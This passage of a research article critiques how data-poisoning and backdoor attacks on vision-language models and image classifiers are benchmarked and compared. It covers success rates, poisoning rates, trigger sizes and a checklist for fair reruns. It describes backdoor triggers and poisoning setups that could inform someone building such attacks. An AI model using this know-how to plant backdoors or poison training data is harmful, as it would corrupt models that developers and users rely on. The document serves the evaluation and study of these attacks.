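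Shadowcast's results depend on the setup even within its own paper. With 50 poisoned samples, the ASR was above 50% on MiniGPT-v2, compared with over 80% and 95% on LLaVA. The ASR also fell when Xu and colleagues prepared the images with one VLM and attacked another. In a separate task, they tried to make LLaVA describe playing video games as good for physical health. LLaVA already did so for about half the test images after training on clean data, so a high ASR on that task would be weaker evidence that the attack worked than the same ASR on the Trump and Biden task.

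Two more experiments would help separate the explanations. If Shadowcast couldn't make a model mistake cars for trucks in the benchmark's setup, dissimilar concepts would not be the only problem. If it could make a model mistake cars for bananas in the original setup, the attack wouldn't need similar concepts.

Like Shadowcast, BadToken scores very differently in different papers. For substitutions on LLaVA, *CBV* reports an ASR of 93.3%, while *BackdoorVLM* reports 25.7%, with a false activation rate of 20.3%. *BackdoorVLM* got a similarly poor result (21.1%) when it trained the same parts of the model, also with LoRA, but used an ordinary loss. BadToken's low score therefore probably comes from training those parts with LoRA rather than from the attack's own loss.

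### What standardised tests of classifiers found

This problem appeared years earlier in research on image classifiers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated four published attacks, two with triggers and two without. They ran each attack 100 times, each time randomly choosing one of ten trained models, the target image and the images to poison. They then changed one condition at a time to see how much each attack's success rate depended on it.

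The two backdoor attacks in the next table are the hidden-trigger attack (HTBA) and an early version of the label-consistent attack by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry.

| Setup | HTBA | Label-consistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup, recreated | 69% | 86% |
| Normalised images with random flips and crops | 11% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 18% | 80% |
| Victim pretrained on a different dataset | 25% | 2% |
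| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 2% | 86% (already true of the original setup) |

Random flips and crops, which are standard in training image classifiers, almost eliminated both attacks. The ranking also depends on the setup. The label-consistent attack leads by 62 points on ResNet-18, but HTBA leads by 23 points when the victim model was pretrained on different data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks with the same limit on pixel changes and the same randomly chosen targets. No attack was best in every setting, and HTBA never scored above 10%. The paper reports two different results for one HTBA test, 10% in the main text and 2% in an appendix.

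*BackdoorBench*, a later and larger project, covers only backdoor attacks. Its extended version (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in shared code and reported 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. The tests covered four datasets, four classifiers and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. *BackdoorBench* left out methods that were hard to reproduce, such as those with many settings or very random results, so the literature as a whole may be less reliable than these tests suggest.

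Most of the attacks were sensitive to a few settings, particularly those that control the strength of the trigger. Which images were poisoned also mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%. Researchers usually choose these images at random, and Wu and colleagues note that repeated runs then often give quite different attack success rates. They also found that Blended, one of the oldest attacks, still worked well against most defences, so an old method can be a strong baseline if researchers run it properly.

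*BackdoorVLM* extends this approach to VLMs, so its figures are easier to compare with one another than with figures from the original papers. However, it reports only one figure for each case, which shows much less about chance variation than the 100 trials by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

### The weak baselines in *CBV*

Guo and colleagues tested five older clean-label attacks on four VLMs and two tasks. All 40 ASRs were between 5.4% and 14.6%, while CBV's were between 83.6% and 87.7%. Differences between training runs are very unlikely to explain this gap of about 70 points.

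The researchers gave every baseline 300 iterations and a perturbation rate of 0.1, which limits changes to the image, and otherwise used the same settings as for CBV. Uniform settings prevent researchers from choosing bad ones for competing attacks. But 300 iterations may be plenty for one attack and far too few for another. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated HTBA for classifiers, they allowed up to 5,000. The perturbation limit is less likely to have weakened the older attacks, because 0.1 appears to be looser than the limit in the original HTBA paper.

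There is a practical argument for stopping at 300 iterations, since more would have made the older clean-label methods even slower. *CBV* reports that the ones it timed took 185 to 218 seconds per poisoned image, compared with 29 for CBV. The same table lists 205 seconds for Shadowcast, although Xu and colleagues needed only 86 seconds for 2,000 steps. Differences in hardware and code could explain this gap, so the timings alone don't show how much computation each method needs.

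Guo and colleagues also tested more versions of CBV than of its baselines, using four image classifiers, three diffusion models and a range of guidance strengths. Testing more versions favours an attack even if the versions are equally good, because the researchers can report the luckiest result. If the results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten will be about 8 points above the average. This effect probably added little to CBV's score, since its ASR hardly changed with the classifier or diffusion model. The more serious concern is that nobody adapted the older attacks to VLMs.

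Another possible explanation for HTBA's low scores is that it transfers poorly to any unfamiliar model, even one that only classifies images. Its ASR was between 6.1% and 12.5% on VLMs, and only 2% on a classifier whose architecture the attacker didn't know.

These experiments show only that the five attacks, as configured, transferred poorly to VLMs, not that a clean-label attack on a VLM needs CBV's method. Guo and colleagues argue that the older methods fail to put enough of the triggered image's meaning into the poisoned images, and that a diffusion model guided by text does this better. Removing the text guidance lowered CBV's ASR from 85.8% to 74.5% on LLaVA and from 83.8% to 72.1% on MiniGPT-v2. Even without it, CBV scored far higher than the older attacks, so something else must account for most of the gap.

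Testing whether the diffusion model is responsible would require replacing it with ordinary pixel changes while keeping CBV's trigger, CLIP guidance and tuning effort. If that version reached 70%, the diffusion model would be useful mainly for making the images look natural. If it stayed near 10%, the case for CBV's method would be much stronger.

### Poisoning rate and number of poisoned samples

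The poisoning rate can decide whether an attack appears to work at all. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger never made LLaVA refuse to answer at a rate of about 1%, but it did so 99.3% of the time at about 5%. In both cases the researchers trained the language model and the connector. They also ran three image triggers at the higher rate in a separate experiment, with these results:

| Goal | Patch, 1% | Patch, 5% | Wave pattern, 1% | Wave pattern, 5% | Blended, 1% | Blended, 5% |
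|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Malicious injection | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreak | 32.3% | 99.7% | 31.0% | 66.1% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Concept substitution | 17.1% | 71.7% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 77.8% |
| Perceptual hijack | 0.6% | 65.4% | 8.6% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 98.1% |

For refusal, a paper's tests would show that Blended works and the other two triggers don't if they were run only at 1%, but would show no meaningful difference among the three if they were run only at 5%. Both results would be correct for their own setup, so a comparison at one rate can't show which attack is stronger in general.

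The benchmark raised the poisoning rate by adding 1,000 poisoned samples instead of 200 to the same 20,000 clean ones. The number of poisoned samples therefore rose with the rate, and the experiment can't show which of them matters. The length of training matters too. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the patch's ASR rose quickly when the researchers trained for more than two passes, though the patch still failed at goals that depend on what the picture shows. Two passes expose the model to poisoned samples 400 times, and five passes do so 1,000 times at the same poisoning rate.

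Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of the examples in each of several datasets of different sizes to separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples. Feature collision and convex polytope, the two attacks without a trigger in the next table, are each meant to make a classifier mislabel one particular image.

| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
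|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| HTBA | 26% | 50% | 53% |
| Label-consistent attack | 6% | 10% | 92% |

Convex polytope is the strongest attack on the smallest dataset and the weakest on the largest, while the reverse is true of the label-consistent attack. Two papers could therefore both report a poisoning rate of 1% but rank these attacks in opposite orders because their datasets differ in size.

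The same number of poisoned samples can have very different effects in datasets of different sizes. In the standardised test, 250 poisoned images gave feature collision a success rate of 93% in a dataset of 2,500, but only 14% in a dataset of 25,000. A paper should therefore report the number of poisoned samples, the size of the dataset and the number of passes through it. A lower poisoning rate can also mean more poisoned samples. In a CLIP dataset of three million pairs, 0.01% is 300 samples, while about 1% in *BackdoorVLM* is 200.

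A higher poisoning rate doesn't always help the attacker. Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) usually rises with the poisoning rate when there is no defence, but that some defences work better at high poisoning rates because the poisoned samples differ more clearly from the clean ones. Comparing attacks at several poisoning rates shows these differences and lets readers judge which rates are realistic for the attacker.

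### A checklist for a fair rerun

Researchers may rerun an attack to check the original result or to test the attack under new conditions. If they change the conditions before reproducing the original result and get a low score, they can't tell whether the attack is fragile or their code is wrong. The following steps keep the two tests separate.

1. Reproduce one result from the original paper, as closely as possible. If this fails, contact the original researchers or report the failure before using the attack as a baseline.
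2. Train every victim from the same weights, on the same clean data, with the same parts trainable. Keep the number of passes, the learning rate and any random flips or crops the same.
3. Give every attack the same poison budget, stated as a number, a rate and a limit on image changes. Test at least one lower and one higher budget.
4. Use the same targets for all attacks, including a similar pair such as car and truck and an unrelated pair such as car and banana. Report how many clean samples show the concept under attack.
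5. Allow the same tuning effort, such as 20 trial settings per attack, instead of imposing identical settings. Choose the best setting on separate validation data, and apply this rule to the new attack as well.
6. Give every attacker the same knowledge of the victim's model, including the same stand-in model where an attack needs one.
7. Repeat each attack with the same set of random seeds, choosing the poisoned images afresh each time. Report every run, or at least the average and the spread.
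8. Score all outputs by the same rule and run the same clean controls. Test an attack without a trigger on ordinary images, and list its result separately.
9. Mark any attack that needed changes as an adapted version, and describe the changes. *BackdoorVLM* does this for MABA by adding an asterisk to its name.

The number of seeds depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If single runs have a standard deviation of s and each attack gets k runs, the 95% margin on the difference between two averages is roughly

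1.96 × s × √(2/k).

With s = 5 points and five runs each, the margin is about 6 points. With s = 15, which is realistic for an unstable attack, it is about 19 points, and even ten runs each reduce it to about 13. Five runs would therefore be enough to confirm the gap between CBV and the older clean-label attacks, but might not be enough to confirm a 9-point difference between CBV and TrojVLM.

Testing six attacks on two VLMs with three budgets, two targets and five seeds takes 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 360 training runs. Even with much smaller models, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials instead of 100 for their most compute-intensive test. Researchers without enough compute for a full comparison would do better to drop some of the attacks than to run each one only once.

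## Checking and rebuilding the comparison table

Readers can check a published table using only the papers it cites, whereas a fair rerun of several attacks can take hundreds of training runs. The check should identify the doubtful cells and show whether the table's conclusion depends on them.

### A check in four steps

1. Write a rule for each column that another person could apply. For "Clean-label", the rule might be that the attacker leaves the existing text unchanged.
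2. For each attack, find the relevant passage in its own paper. The threat model usually covers access and labels, and the experimental setup covers triggers and models.
3. Mark the cell "agreed" if the passage supports it, "disputed" if sources conflict or the answer depends on the definition, and "untested" if nobody has reported the evidence that the rule requires.
4. Change each disputed or untested cell and see whether the conclusion survives.

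Checking each attack's own paper guards against mistakes in second-hand descriptions. For example, a caption in *CBV* credits BadToken to the researchers who developed Qwen-VL, although the comparison table cites the right paper. The caption error is harmless, but a similar error in a table cell might mislead readers.

The rules should also specify which version of an attack to rate. Lyu and colleagues tested TrojVLM with six kinds of patch, including a barely visible noise pattern, and reported that it worked with all of them. Rating the stealthiest version of each attack could therefore give TrojVLM a tick for the stealth of its triggered inputs. Rating the version used for the main results is safer, because the ticks and the success rates then apply to the same version.

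### The nine cells that matter most

In the table in *CBV*, only CBV has all four properties. Changing a single cell would overturn this conclusion if it removed one of CBV's four ticks or gave a fourth tick to one of the five attacks that have three, so this applies to only nine of the 48 cells.

Below, an attack gets the stealth mark if a person browsing the dataset wouldn't notice the poisoned images, and the VLM mark if it was designed for VLMs that write text. The other two columns follow the definitions in *CBV*.

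| Cell | Mark in *CBV* | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast, clean-label | ✗ | Disputed, depends on the definition |
| Narcissus, SAA, IP and GB, targeting VLMs | ✗ | Agreed, all four designed for classifiers |
| CBV, trigger stealthiness | ✓ | Untested, no trial with inspectors |
| CBV, clean-label | ✓ | Agreed, text unchanged |
| CBV, no training manipulation | ✓ | Agreed, attacker only publishes data |
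| CBV, targeting VLMs | ✓ | Agreed |

Some of these entries would change under different rules. If the last column recorded whether an attack works on VLMs, GB's cross would become "untested", because GB is the only classifier attack in the table that Guo and colleagues didn't run on a VLM. If GB were then shown to work on one, it would have four ticks. CBV's tick for stealth would also become "untested" if the stealth rule covered triggered inputs.

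### What happens when a cell changes

| Change to the table | Attacks with four ticks |
|---|---|
| None | CBV |
| TrojVLM gets a cross for training manipulation | CBV |
| HTBA gets a tick for stealth, to match SAA | CBV |
| "Clean-label" requires only that the text fits the image | CBV and Shadowcast |
| Same definition, but only attacks with a trigger are listed | CBV |
| CBV gets a cross for stealth | None |

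Correcting TrojVLM's cell makes the table more accurate but doesn't change the conclusion, because TrojVLM was already missing two ticks. Fixing the inconsistency between HTBA and SAA doesn't change the conclusion either.

Shadowcast's cell affects the claim that only CBV has four ticks. Xu and colleagues' definition requires only that text and image match, so Shadowcast also has four ticks under it. The claim holds under the stricter definition in *CBV*.

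The claim could also hold under the looser definition if the table listed only attacks with a trigger. Shadowcast acts on ordinary photographs and has no trigger, so its tick for "Trigger stealthiness" doesn't apply. Removing its row would be reasonable in a table of backdoor attacks, but the caption would have to explain the omission because Shadowcast is the closest competitor.

### Other table formats

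*BackdoorVLM* describes ten attacks in a table that uses categories instead of ticks. Its columns give the type of trigger, the behaviour the attacker wants, the level of control and the part of the model that training changes. An entry such as "data-level" or "adaptor" isn't better or worse than another, so the table doesn't rank the attacks. It is less useful for judging claims of stealth, because it has no column for how visible the trigger is or how well the text matches the image.

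Categories need rules too. The table wrongly lists Shadowcast's trigger type as "Image", though the attack has no trigger. The benchmark's results table is better here, with a dash for Shadowcast where it lists other attacks' success rates without the trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues rate attack families by how large a footprint they leave in three places. "Adaptive" attacks try to keep poisoned images close to clean ones in the model's features. In "supply-chain" attacks, the attacker controls the training or edits the model.

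| Attack family | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blend | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Imperceptible | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adaptive | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Supply-chain | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

These ratings show trade-offs that a tick would hide, and readers can check them against the published measurements. Tajalli and colleagues state in the caption that the table is not a leaderboard. However, they give no cut-offs for the ratings, and "mixed" can mean two things. The two adaptive attacks have middling input footprints, at 0.57 and 0.69 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. The two supply-chain attacks are at 0.27 and 0.86, so their "mixed" rating averages a small footprint and a large one.

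The table in *Shadowcast* is closer to the one in *CBV*. It is a grid with two kinds of attack, data poisoning and attacks on a finished model, and three kinds of target: image classifiers, language models and VLMs. Each of the six boxes has a tick or a cross for three criteria:

- The attack affects people who make ordinary requests.
- Human inspection doesn't reveal the attack.
- The attack can mislead people with free-form text.

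In Shadowcast's table, only the box for poisoning attacks on VLMs has three ticks, and Xu and colleagues place their own attack there. They chose criteria that their attack meets, which is normal in a paper that introduces an attack, and each criterion is relevant to the threat they describe. CBV would miss at least the first tick, because it changes the answer only when an image carries the trigger. Shadowcast is itself one tick short in CBV's table.

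The table also rates whole classes of attack. TrojVLM and BadToken both poison VLMs, so they would belong in the box with three ticks, even though a person who read their poisoned captions could notice that they don't match the images.

### A precedent from research on passwords

Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2012) dealt with the same problems on a larger scale in *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, which rated 35 proposed replacements for web passwords on 25 properties. The paper won a prestigious award 14 years after publication, according to a University of Cambridge news item (Gardner, 2026).

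Each property has a short name and a definition, and the researchers warn readers to rely on the definition rather than the name. They rate each scheme as offering the property, almost offering it or not offering it. Many of the definitions include criteria for "almost". For example, a scheme fully resists observation if watching someone log in doesn't help an attacker to impersonate them. It almost resists observation if the attacker would have to watch more than about 10 to 20 times.

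The same approach would suit the "Clean-label" column. A full rating could require unchanged text, and a partial rating could require new text that fits the image. CBV would then get a full rating and Shadowcast a partial one, so readers could see that Shadowcast comes close to the stricter standard.

Bonneau and colleagues considered finer scores but worried about being "precisely wrong". If one scheme gets 0.9 for a property, raters have to decide whether another should get 0.6 or 0.7, and few can do that consistently across a large table.

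"The Quest to Replace Passwords" counts a property as offered when it doesn't apply to a scheme, because nothing can go wrong in that respect. For example, a memorized password gets the full rating for resisting theft because there is no physical object to steal. By this rule, Shadowcast would get a tick for stealth in use, since it has no trigger for a defender to notice. A separate "not applicable" rating is better for backdoor attacks, because an attacker without a trigger can't choose which photographs of the target will produce the false answer, and a tick would hide that loss of control.

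One researcher rated a scheme on every property, and others reviewed the ratings for errors. The researchers also compared the ratings within each column to make sure they had treated all the schemes alike. Checking the stealth column in *CBV* this way would probably have caught the different marks for HTBA and SAA.

The researchers disclosed that they had helped design four of the schemes and invited readers to check that they had been impartial. None of the 35 schemes offered all 25 properties, and none kept every advantage of ordinary passwords.

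They refused to add up the ratings. For readers who wanted a total anyway, they gave the formula

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼ bᵢⱼ,

where bᵢⱼ is the rating of scheme i on property j, from 0 to 1, and Wⱼ is the weight of that property. They suggested no weights, because the right ones depend on what the scheme is for. They also pointed out that a very poor result on one property can rule a scheme out, however many others it offers. Two of the schemes took two to three minutes per login, which would probably prevent widespread use even if everything else about them were ideal.

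### A replacement table

The two tables below replace the ticks for five of the attacks. Both cover the version of each attack that produced its main results. The first table describes what the attacker does.

| Attack | Visible change in training | Visible change in use | Text edits | Attacker access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | Same patch | Inserts fixed text that doesn't fit the image | Controls the data and the training |
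| BadToken | Logo of 30 × 30 pixels | Same logo | Swaps a word or adds text | Trains and releases the model |
| Shadowcast | Faint, at most 8/255 per pixel value | None, no trigger | Writes new text that fits the image | Adds data made with an image encoder |
| Narcissus | Faint pattern, at most 16/255 on CIFAR-10 | Same pattern, at most 48/255 | None | Adds data, has examples of the target class |
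| CBV | Repainted region, natural in published examples | Faint pattern, visibility unknown | None | Publishes a dataset made with CLIP |

The second table gives the results, using questions from the VQA v2 dataset wherever possible. "Unknown" means the table has no suitable figure, not that the figure is zero.

| Attack | Models tested | ASR with trigger | ASR without trigger | Change from a matched clean baseline |
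|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 99.6% | 0.0% | Unknown (−0.6 points from a model with less training) |
| BadToken | LLaVA-1.5, a MiniGPT model | LLaVA 65.2% | 2% | Unknown (−0.95 points from the original model) |
| Shadowcast | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 | Not applicable | LLaVA over 95%, as intended | Unknown |
| Narcissus | ResNet18, VGG16, ViT-Small, four VLMs | ResNet18 100%, LLaVA 5.4% | Unknown | ResNet18 −0.3 points |
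| CBV | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen2.5-VL, InstructBLIP | LLaVA 84.9% | Unknown | Unknown (−3.35 points from a baseline with unstated training) |

Shadowcast's figure comes from its Trump-to-Biden test, and the ResNet18 figures for Narcissus come from CIFAR-10. The change for BadToken is in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, while the changes for TrojVLM and CBV are in question-answering accuracy. These differences are one reason not to sort the table by its last column.

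A single figure in the table can also leave out important details. BadToken's 65.2% is the average for five word swaps in question answering, while the same swaps averaged 97.4% for captions. The five attacks that add text to the output averaged 99.6% for captions but only 28.2% for questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that short answers leave less room for a long addition. Each test used only 100 images, so the 2% without the trigger is about two images per swap. It is also unclear which model was the second one tested, because the paper calls it MiniGPT-v2 in the setup and MiniGPT-4 in the results.

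The entry for Narcissus leaves out even more variation. *Narcissus* (2022) reports that the attack works when the attacker poisons 0.05% of the training data or less. In the footprint study, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, its ASR on ResNet18 was 98.9% for CIFAR-10, 33.1% for CIFAR-100 and 13.6% for Imagenette. Across all four datasets and both poisoning rates, its clean accuracy stayed between 0.5 points below and 1 point above that of a clean model trained under the shared protocol. These results come from single runs, but Narcissus is the only one of the five attacks with something close to a matched baseline in the table.

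No attack is best in every column of the new tables. The entries for text edits and models tested show what is new about CBV. The new tables also add a column for whether a backdoor activates by mistake, which the original table lacked, and CBV's entry there is "unknown".

### The footprint study's reporting template

A longer report on a single attack can include evidence that doesn't fit in a comparison. Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting the threat model, poisoning rate, clean accuracy and ASR first, then measures of the attack's footprint in the input, features and parameters. To support a claim that an attack is stealthy in general, they ask for at least one measure from each of the three.

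The table below fills in this template for Narcissus on CIFAR-10 and CBV on LLaVA's captions. The comparison model's clean score is in brackets.

| Item | Narcissus, ResNet18 | CBV, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Attacker supplies data | Attacker supplies data |
| Poisoning rate | 5% | 5% |
| Clean score | Accuracy 94.4% (94.7%) | CIDEr 121.1 (131.2) |
| ASR | 100% | 85.8% |
| Input, by pixel | PSNR 24.2 dB in training, 14.9 dB in use | PSNR 23.8 dB in training, unknown in use |
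| Input, perceptual | SSIM 0.818 in training, 0.532 in use | SSIM about 0.71 in training, unknown in use |
| Features, overall separation | Silhouette score 0.491 | Unknown |
| Features, by original class | CDBI 0.767 | Unknown |
| Parameters, response to trigger | TAC 6.23 | Unknown |
| Parameters, influence on output | UCLC 7.37 (clean model 6.09) | Unknown |

The template should include the poisoning rate because it can change how detectable a successful attack is. At a rate of 0.3%, Narcissus still had an ASR of 98.9% on CIFAR-10, but its silhouette score fell from 0.491 to −0.007. By this measure, the poisoned images went from fairly easy to almost impossible to separate from the clean ones. Reporting either silhouette score without the poisoning rate would therefore give a misleading impression of the attack.

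For VLMs, the template also needs to cover the false activation rate, who wrote the text and whether the text fits the image. Its parameter measures would need new definitions for transformers, and Tajalli and colleagues suggest looking at attention heads or whole blocks. They warn that attackers can optimise directly against any fixed set of measures, so a good result on the template shows only that the footprints it measures are small.

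### Inferences that fail

Counting ticks treats every property as equally important. In the table from *CBV*, Shadowcast and Narcissus both have three ticks, but Shadowcast lacks "Clean-label" and Narcissus lacks VLM. A company that fine-tunes VLMs might weight the VLM column at 3 and the others at 1, which puts Shadowcast ahead by 5 to 3. Somebody studying attackers who can't change the text might weight "Clean-label" at 3 instead, which puts Narcissus ahead by 5 to 3. CBV has every tick, so it comes first with any positive weights. Its lead therefore depends on which columns the table includes, and changing the weights can't test that choice.

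The properties also affect one another. BadToken has a cross for clean-label and another for manipulating training, but its victims receive only the finished model and never see the mismatched captions. The mismatch is therefore only a slight disadvantage for the attacker, and counting both crosses against BadToken overstates its weakness.

A reader also cannot assume that an attack could gain a missing tick and keep its other strengths. Yuan and colleagues replaced BadToken's logo with faint noise of at most 16/255, which might merit a tick for stealth. The ASR for turning "dog" into "cat" fell from 98% to 80%, and the false activation rate rose from 1% to 56%. Bonneau and colleagues give a similar warning about combining two login methods, citing evidence that people choose much weaker passwords when they know a second method also protects the account.

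A cross can mean that an attack was designed for another target, that nobody has run the test, or that the attack needs a different kind of access, so it shouldn't be read as a failure. Even a failed test may show little about what an attack can do in other conditions. For example, *Narcissus* reports success rates 30 to 64 times as high as those of earlier clean-label attacks. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the earlier attacks must have scored at most 3.3% in that comparison. Schwarzschild and colleagues got far higher rates for two older clean-label attacks in the attacks' original setups, so the large ratio mostly shows that the earlier attacks barely worked in the *Narcissus* setup.

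Real-world danger depends on facts that none of these tables include, such as how many developers use a poisoned dataset, whether they filter it, how often the trigger appears and how much harm the false output does. Suppose ten in 1,000 developers train on a poisoned dataset whose attack has an ASR of 85%, and one in 1,000 trains on another whose attack has an ASR of 95%. If everything else is equal, the attack with the lower ASR produces about nine times as many false outputs.

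The harm is also hard to infer from the experiments. Guo and colleagues warn that attacks like CBV could cause failures in medical image analysis and self-driving cars, but in their tests the attacks replace people and objects with other things in captions and answers about everyday photographs. Yuan and colleagues simulated a driving assistant that reports a red traffic light as green and a medical assistant that recommends harmful drugs. Those simulations make the possible harm more concrete, but they don't show how likely anyone is to deploy such a model. An attack with few ticks can also be dangerous, because an attacker gains nothing by hiding the patch or keeping the captions accurate if the developer never looks at the training data.
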